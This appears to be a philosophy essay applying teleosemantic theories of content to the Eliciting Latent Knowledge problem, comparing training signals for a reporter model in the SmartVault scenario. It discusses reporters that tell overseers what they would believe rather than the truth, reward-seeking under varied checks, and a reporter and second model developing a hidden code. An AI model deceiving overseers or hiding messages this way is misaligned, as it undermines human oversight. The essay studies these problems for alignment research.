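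Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, develops a careful version of the objection. He agrees with Millikan that we can't assume Swampman is an example of a thinker. Instead, he uses Swampman the way biologists use cardboard cut-outs of worms to study toads. The cardboard isn't real prey, but if a toad snaps at it anyway, the features it lacks don't matter to the toad's response. Similarly, we can test whether explanations in cognitive science rely on history by taking the history away and seeing whether they still work.

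Richmond therefore imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both groups would record brain activity and build models that refer to representations, and he sees no reason why either group's models should predict or explain behaviour less well than the other's. He concludes that such explanations don't depend on a history of selection. He answers the objection that Swampman has already learned a little since the lightning struck by saying that we can send him to the laboratory sooner.

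This would be even simpler with the two reporters, since the research groups would receive identical files. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, would go further and say that neither group needs content at all. In her view, the explanation consists of correlations between internal states and the world, together with the way the states interact, and saying that a state represents an edge is just a convenient shorthand.

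Richmond limits his conclusion to explanations of how a system's physical organisation supports abilities like memory and navigation. Teleosemanticists should probably concede this much. Both groups could explain how their file gets from the predictor's state to "yes", and both could predict a "yes" after a hidden theft. But neither group can tell from the weights whether that "yes" is a mistake. Shea would say that we need content, and therefore history, to decide this. Richmond answers that scientists can study patterns of behaviour without calling them successes, or define success without mentioning selection. Success is easy to define that way in the SmartVault, because the overseer wants to keep the diamond, and a "yes" that leads her to lose it is bad for her wherever the file came from.

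The trained reporter's history explains why there is a device whose answers usually agree with the facts about a diamond, while only coincidence explains the duplicate. This difference concerns how the two files came about and doesn't affect what either will do next, so the objection seems correct as far as the overseer's practical needs go. History can still provide a standard for judging an answer right or wrong that doesn't depend on what a particular user wants.

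### Functions that look forward

A theory can give the duplicate content immediately by defining functions in terms of benefits that don't lie in the past. Nanay analyses a trait's function in terms of what would contribute to the organism's fitness. *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, an extended abstract, proposes that a trait's function is what it is under selection pressure to do now, and extends the idea to machine learning. A network's loss landscape assigns a loss to every possible setting of its weights, much as a fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible combination of traits. The trained reporter and its duplicate have the same weights, so they occupy the same point on any loss landscape.

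Shea rejects forward-looking functions partly because there would be too many of them, since almost any effect would be beneficial in some circumstances. He gives the example of the cartoon character Mr Magoo, whose blunders work out well through lucky accidents. The duplicate's "yes" would help an overseer if the diamond was there, a broker if viewers would think it was there, and a thief if it kept the guards away. Nothing about the file makes any one of these effects its function.

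Present selection pressure would narrow the choice, but a file that nobody has found is under no pressure. Once people are using it, what its answers mean depends on what those people would do next. If a laboratory is about to retrain it on human labels, the pressure favours agreement with people, but if the overseer will delete any reporter that loses diamonds, it favours true answers. The same would apply to the trained reporter, so once training had stopped, the labels that shaped it would no longer affect what its answers mean.

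Shea's other reason is that functions should help to explain why a system does what it does. Past benefits can explain this, but likely future benefits don't. Defenders of forward-looking functions can reply that they want to explain when behaviour will succeed, not why it exists. That seems a fair answer, so the more serious problem is that there are so many possible functions.

The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers a similar choice with AI in mind. It distinguishes things that some process has optimised from things whose structure merely looks optimised, and treats the choice between them as largely a matter of preference. If structure is enough for meaning, Swampman has thoughts, but "1+1=2" would apparently also mean something when atoms of gas spell it out by chance, as they briefly will somewhere in the universe.

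A comment on the post suggests a way to avoid this result. The gas is an "empty vehicle" that a reader can put to use, whereas Swampman contains both a mechanism that produces states and another that acts on them. The reporter falls between the two, because it produces answers from the predictor's state but the overseer acts on them. By this standard, neither the duplicate's printed answers nor the trained reporter's would have content until somebody used them.

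## Would another training signal change the verdict?

A file that arises by chance can get a function only from what happens to it afterwards, but a trained reporter already has a history, and its trainers decide what that history includes. They could score its answers against something other than labels from people who watch the video.

On Shea's theory, a new scoring method can give the reporter a new task and so change the content of its answers. The scoring method matters less on Millikan's theory, because the builders still intend to get true answers and the overseer still wants to keep the diamond. On this theory, a new method changes the content during training only if the training includes something that uses the answers, as some proposals do.

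### Judges who know more

Christiano and colleagues suggest asking a trusted person to operate the SmartVault by hand, try to fool other people who watch the video, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and wrongly concludes that the footage is genuine.

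Labels like these put the original human simulator at a great disadvantage, because it draws the same conclusions as an observer. An observer who thought of three of the hundred weaknesses at random would include the right one 3% of the time, so the simulator would disagree with about 970 labels in every 1,000 cases of such tampering. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of its answers, these disagreements add about 4,460 nats to its loss, nearly ten times what the 100 mistakes about glare add to the direct translator's.

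On Shea's theory, then, the human-judgement reading fails in its original form. Training now rewards agreement with the operator, who knows about the tampering from having planned it, rather than the answer a person would give after watching the video. But it doesn't follow that the reporter's answer is about the diamond. An operator who wrote the label from the plan alone, without checking the vault, would write "no" even if the theft had failed. Even when the theft succeeded, the plan would cause both the theft and the label, and the diamond's absence wouldn't cause the label. In that respect the operator's labels are worse than an observer's, which at least depend on a picture of the pedestal. The trainers could fix this by having the operator look inside the vault before writing the label.

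"What the operator would say" is also odd as the content of answers about plans that the SmartVault's own AI has chosen, since those plans have no human operator. The nearest sensible substitute is what a person would conclude after considering every relevant idea a human could have. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that works this way. It makes the best inference a person could make from the footage and the actions, as if checking for all hundred weaknesses. It gets an operator's tampering wrong only when the predictor has missed the tampering too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so no label favours the translator over it. The two give different answers when the SmartVault exploits something no human knows, such as a fact about transistors.

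When tampering fools the predictor, the operator's label penalises the translator for faithfully reporting the predictor's mistaken state. These labels therefore count against another candidate meaning, that the answers are about the predictor's state, even though a reporter that sees only that state can't do any better.

Trainers could go further and use AI assistants to teach people things they don't yet understand, so that operators could plan and label tampering that no unaided person would think of. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but object that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that also explains it to people. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second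 might take far more resources to train. With limited resources, people would get the best understanding those resources allowed, and a reporter that reasoned within that understanding would match every label.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers letting people adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the video. That model might have no variable for diamonds or robbers, and then people could use it to label only the video.

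As the judge improves, the human-judgement reading and the world reading differ on fewer cases, but they still differ on the thefts the overseer most needs to know about. On Millikan's theory, the answers were supposed to be about the diamond from the start, so a better judge only makes the reporter more accurate.

### Hidden sensors and later discoveries

Christiano and colleagues say that trainers would be better off with labels that came from the facts rather than from a person's judgement. If the trainers hid a scale under the pedestal and a program turned its reading into a "yes" or a "no", the human-judgement interpretation would have no support, because nobody would form an opinion between the diamond and the label. On Shea's theory, the reporter would then resemble the animals that learn about number from a fixed rule connecting number with reward.

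But training might have selected the reporter for matching the scale's reading. If a thief left a lead weight of the right size, the label would be "yes", and training would reward the reporter for answering "yes".

Checking later causes similar trouble. If an inspector opens the vault every morning, and a thief takes the diamond at midnight and returns it before dawn, the whole night will be labelled "yes". In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a robber puts up a fake screen that later rips. Trainers could then correct the label for the night of the theft, but not if the screen never ripped. A reporter that predicted whether any clue would ever turn up would therefore match every label. If its "yes" meant that no clue would turn up, that "yes" would be true even after a theft that left no clues.

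In one sense every training signal has this gap, because a fact can change the weights only by affecting the computer that does the training. The same is true of animals. A grape affects what a macaque learns through its taste and a chain of events in the brain, yet Shea says the function of the reach is to get the grape. If an intermediate step were enough to prevent a representation from being about the world, no animal could learn to represent food.

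The macaque has an advantage over the reporter, because evolution, learning and survival all give its reaching the function of getting food. Shea thinks content explains most when these sources coincide, and cases with only one source are more marginal. The reporter has only one source, its learning from the scale. That makes the diamond a weaker candidate for content than the grape, but doesn't rule it out.

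Varied checks strengthen the case that the reporter represents the diamond. Suppose a hidden scale, an X-ray machine or a jeweller, chosen at random, scores each answer. The "yes" labels then have the diamond's presence in common. Shea allows for this kind of grouping when he says that responses to light and to sound may look like separate processes but belong together if both serve to track distance. It seems contrived to say that the reporter's function is to match whichever check applies if it can't tell which one will score it, because it can't then have a separate disposition for each.

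Some arithmetic shows how far the gap narrows. Suppose a lead weight fools the scale but not the X-ray or the jeweller, and the predictor has modelled all this. The label will be correct two times in three. A reporter that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of

(2/3 × 0.010) + (1/3 × 4.605) ≈ 1.54 nats.

A reporter that predicts the label gives the true answer a probability of 2/3, and its expected loss is about 0.64 nats. Training still favours predicting the label, but both reporters now report that the diamond has probably gone. With the scale alone, the label predictor would have given a high probability that the diamond was there.

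The trainers could also keep only the questions on which all three checks agree. If each check fails independently one time in a hundred, all three fail together about one time in a million. But the failures may not be independent, because one clever plan could defeat all three checks, just as it could defeat extra cameras.

Variety may not discourage a reporter that works out what its grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that the usual fix for a model that has learned a shortcut is to add training cases in which the shortcut fails. This kind of reporter passes the new cases too. Variety may even help such models emerge, as in the toy model of *Physics of RL*. The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate Højmark and colleagues' result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after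 reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear.

Still, on Shea's theory, training alone supports the world reading most strongly when the checks are varied and independent. Even a reporter that predicted what each check would show would nearly always have to work out where the diamond was.

### A second AI that relies on the answers

Many of the prize-winning proposals in the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest involved training the reporter to be useful to another AI. In one design, the reporter answers questions in human language, and a second model forecasts the video using only those answers. A human simulator would leave out whatever people can't work out from the footage. If an accurate forecast sometimes needs that information, the simulator will do worse than a direct translator. The trainers also keep scoring the reporter against human labels, to keep its language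 close to ours.

Training the reporter alongside a second model that uses its answers puts a consumer inside the training. The second model learns to respond to the answers in ways that work, and the reporter learns to give answers the second model can use. They adapt to each other much as hens and chicks did, so on Millikan's theory the answers can have content before the overseer hears any of them.

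That content depends on the second model's job. Suppose its job is to forecast the video, and a thief has corrupted the camera so that it will keep showing a diamond. If "yes" leads the second model to forecast a picture of a diamond, the forecast will be right. Its success depends on the camera showing a diamond, so "yes" is about the footage. The answer has to be about the diamond itself only where the difference between a real diamond and a faked image will show up on video, as when a fake screen later rips.

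In the most common version in the contest, the second model had to guess the predictor's activations, which would make the reporter's answers about the predictor's state. Other entries had the second model defend the sensors or tamper with them. If it had to guard the diamond, "yes" would be about the diamond, at least if the trainers could tell whether it had succeeded. They would need a scale or an inspector to tell, which brings back the problem of matching a record. Shea's theory gives much the same results, because the reporter's task is to help the second model do its job, whatever that is.

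Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a related development in robotics, where models such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images, language and movements together. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that have the right results in the world. They had argued that merely attaching a language model to a robot wouldn't give the model any new power to refer to things, but they think this kind of joint training could.

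The Alignment Research Center's main objection is that the reporter and the second model could develop a code. If there are four equally natural ways of saying that the diamond is there, the choice between them can carry two bits of information, and a hundred such answers can carry 200. The trainers could allow only "yes" and "no" and require the answers to be consistent. But the reporter could still encode messages in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as questions about what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. If the footage doesn't settle whether somebody has tampered with the camera, nobody can check that answer either, so the answer that matters most to the overseer might be part of the code.

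Teleosemantics implies that the code in this objection would be meaningful. Suppose the reporter says that there is a boulder in a certain lunar crater, and this has helped the second model to expect a camera fault. On Millikan's theory, the answer is then a signal between the two models that means the camera will fail. The signal could be true even if there is no boulder and the English sentence is false. Including a consumer in the training therefore makes it easier to say that the answers mean something, but harder for the overseer to know what they mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider it possible that AI systems have contents that don't match any human concepts.

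The human labels are supposed to prevent this by tying the words to their ordinary use. But they can do that only for questions people can answer, and on those questions the reporter again has to satisfy a human judge.

### Answers that only have to fit together

Trainers could also do without labels and require only that the answers be consistent. Burns and three colleagues tried this with language models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They took each question in two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and trained a probe to turn the model's activations into a probability for each version. If these probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the loss is

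(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because otherwise the probe could satisfy the first by giving 0.5 to everything.

A probe has a loss of zero if it gives 1 to every true version and 0 to every false one, if it does the reverse, or if it gives 1 to whichever version a person would say and 0 to the other. For ten questions, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to give 1 to one version of each question and 0 to the other, and all have a loss of zero. The probe's simple form rules out many of them, since it must rely on a pattern in the activations, but the loss is no lower for truth than for any other pattern that separates the versions in this way.

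Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this point in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) and showed that it matters in practice. The probe could learn which of two irrelevant words they had attached at random to each text. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn to track her opinion, which would make it close to a human simulator.

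On Shea's theory, this signal gives the answers no content about the vault. The reporter's task is to be consistent, and facts about the diamond explain its success at that no better than facts about Alice do. A defender of the method could reply that the probe is supposed to find a state that already has content, because the predictor's own training selected it for tracking the diamond, and not to create content itself. That is a reasonable description of the method's purpose, but the loss can't show which state the probe has found.

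Richer tests of consistency might do better. If tampering occurs in two nearly identical cases and a reporter mentions it only in the one where people can see it, the trainers have reason to suspect a human simulator. But a reporter could learn to give answers that pass whatever consistency tests people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive. Keeping false answers consistent across many unpredictable comparisons might take more computation than telling the truth.

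Consistency training has no consumer, so on Millikan's theory the answers must get their content from the builders' intention or, later, from the overseer. Somebody also has to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true", because the loss doesn't determine that either.

### Models that describe another model's activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. Some training questions were about instructions the other model had received, such as to talk like a pirate, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text it had read. The oracles also had to predict up to twenty tokens before or after the ones that had produced the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the dataset of questions about instructions and with predicting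 neighbouring text as a training objective.

One of the yes-or-no questions was whether a statement was true, and its label depends on the statement itself, however the other model represents it. If the other model represented a false statement as true, an oracle that translated its activations faithfully would be marked wrong. The training therefore mixes two standards, what the activations contain and how the world is, which agree only where the other model is right.

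The oracles do extract some information from the activations. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internal states. On facts about invented people, the oracles scored about 14% for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Li and colleagues' verbaliser scored 0.00 on similar facts. However, the oracles guess wrongly quite often, and their training did not teach them to express doubt.

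A standard objection is that such a device might work out what text the other model was reading and answer from the text alone. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence against this. It used versions of the same models that each concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions gave the concealed word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text, but another version's word at no more than 2.8%. All three versions of a model received the same message from the user, so restating that message can't explain the difference.

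These descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder, a method that uses no labels once training is under way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If we apply this to the predictor's state z and write d for the description and R(d) for the rebuilt state, both models learn to reduce

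‖z − R(d)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the copy. In their experiments, the copies captured between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations.

The rebuilding model is a consumer in Millikan's sense. It learns alongside the describing model, and it does its job well only if the description fits the activation. Its success doesn't depend on what happens to the diamond, so the description is about the predictor's state. Shea's theory gives the same result, because the task is to convey what is needed to rebuild that state. So if a theft fooled the predictor, a description of the diamond as safe would be correct.

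That may be all that eliciting latent knowledge requires. Christiano and colleagues formally state the problem as finding a reporter that never gives an answer the predictor unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. A reporter that passed on the predictor's own mistakes would meet this standard, so the overseer would need a separate reason to trust the predictor.

However, a description can identify a state without being true of it, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a state described as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as being the model's decision to soften bad news. Mentioning those words might be enough to rebuild the state. If somebody replaced the claim about softening bad news with the claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to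 the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt state.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for a more favourable view. Removing a true claim about the text from a description damaged the copy more than removing a false one. But false claims on a related subject helped more than false claims on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that we should expect this if the score rewards getting close to the right activation rather than truth as such. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. The claim is false when read as English, but it may be only slightly inaccurate as a signal to the rebuilding model, because it leads that model close to the right activation.

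Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require descriptions to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep the descriptions readable by starting both models on summaries written by Claude and penalising the describing model for drifting too far from that style. They also tested some descriptions by editing them. When one suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", they rewrote it to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from each version, and pushed the model's state in the direction of the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. The overseer's engineers could similarly change "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there" and see whether the predictor's forecasts changed to match. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show that a word picks out a state with effects, but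 they think further evidence is needed to show that the state does what the description says.

Other researchers use different standards of correctness for the same kind of description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation, and expressly sets aside whether it is grounded in the world. One test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks whether the description reveals the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. That is a fact about the writer, so the test treats the description as a source of knowledge about the world.

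### Mixed and successive training

The table gives the verdict on each signal used alone, before any overseer has relied on the answers.

| Signal | What the answers are about on Shea's theory | What they are about on Millikan's theory | Objection that returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the operator, or from people with AI assistants | What a better-informed person would conclude | The diamond, because of the builders' intention | The best human inference matches every label |
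| Hidden sensors and later discoveries | The diamond, if the checks are varied and independent; otherwise perhaps one record | The diamond, because of the builders' intention | One plan might defeat every check |
| Success of a second AI | Whatever the second AI's job depends on | The same | The two models may develop a code |
| Consistency among answers | Nothing in the vault | The diamond, because of the builders' intention | False stories can be consistent too |
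| Rebuilding activations from descriptions | The predictor's state | The same | A description can identify a state without being true of it |

Laboratories seldom train on one signal alone. Suppose people label 9,000 questions and a hidden scale labels 1,000 more. If the reporter can tell which source labels a question, perhaps because the scale is used only for complicated plans, it can learn to agree with people about simple plans and with the scale about complicated ones. Shea allows one system to have several functions, so "yes" might then have a different content for each kind of question. If the reporter can't tell, it needs a single disposition that does well on both kinds, and the obvious candidate is answering correctly about the diamond.

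An equation from evolutionary biology can measure how a mixture affects a trait such as truthfulness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* derives it for reinforcement learning. Let s be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that answer. The change in the average level of truthfulness is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

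the covariance between being true and becoming more probable. The paper tested the equation on a small language model that earned rewards only for correct arithmetic, while a user's hints were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The equation closely tracked how the pull of wrong hints changed during training, although the reward never depended on following a hint.

In the easy cases, truth and agreement with people have the same covariance with ω, because the same answers have both properties. Adding questions on which people are wrong makes the two covariances differ. The equation still can't show which trait training selected *for*, because it doesn't distinguish a trait that produces success from one that merely accompanies it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common,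 which may help make this distinction.

Suppose a laboratory trains the reporter first on human labels and later on hidden sensors. Shea calls his account a "very modern history" theory of functions, because an individual's recent learning can give it functions regardless of its evolutionary past. He borrows the idea from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who looks to a trait's most recent evolutionary function. This suggests that the later training should count for more. But Shea doesn't say that a new function cancels an old one, and he allows functions from different sources to conflict.

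A sensible rule would be that later training overrides earlier training for the dispositions it tests again. If the autumn's questions include easy ones, the reporter's answers to those have survived because they matched the sensors. If the autumn's questions are only about complicated plans, the answers to easy questions are left over from the spring. Even then, the two sets of answers may not be separable. If a single internal state produces "yes" in both, Shea's requirement that a system's contents fit together is a reason to give that state the same meaning in both.

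Experiments suggest that earlier training can have lasting effects on behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with a second object. They tested which of two objects the agents chose, using 276 different pairs. The retrained agents still valued features of the first object, even features the second one lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second object. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably.

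A reporter is very different from an agent in a maze, but the same thing could happen to it. After training on human labels in the spring, it might respond strongly to how the footage looks. Most of the autumn's labels would also fit how the footage looks, so the reporter might learn little about the diamond from the few that didn't. Training on the sensors first might work better. If the autumn's training failed, Shea's theory would imply that it had given the reporter no new task, because the reporter still couldn't do what the new labels rewarded. On Millikan's theory, the laboratory's intention in the autumn could give the reporter a new function even if its weights had hardly changed.
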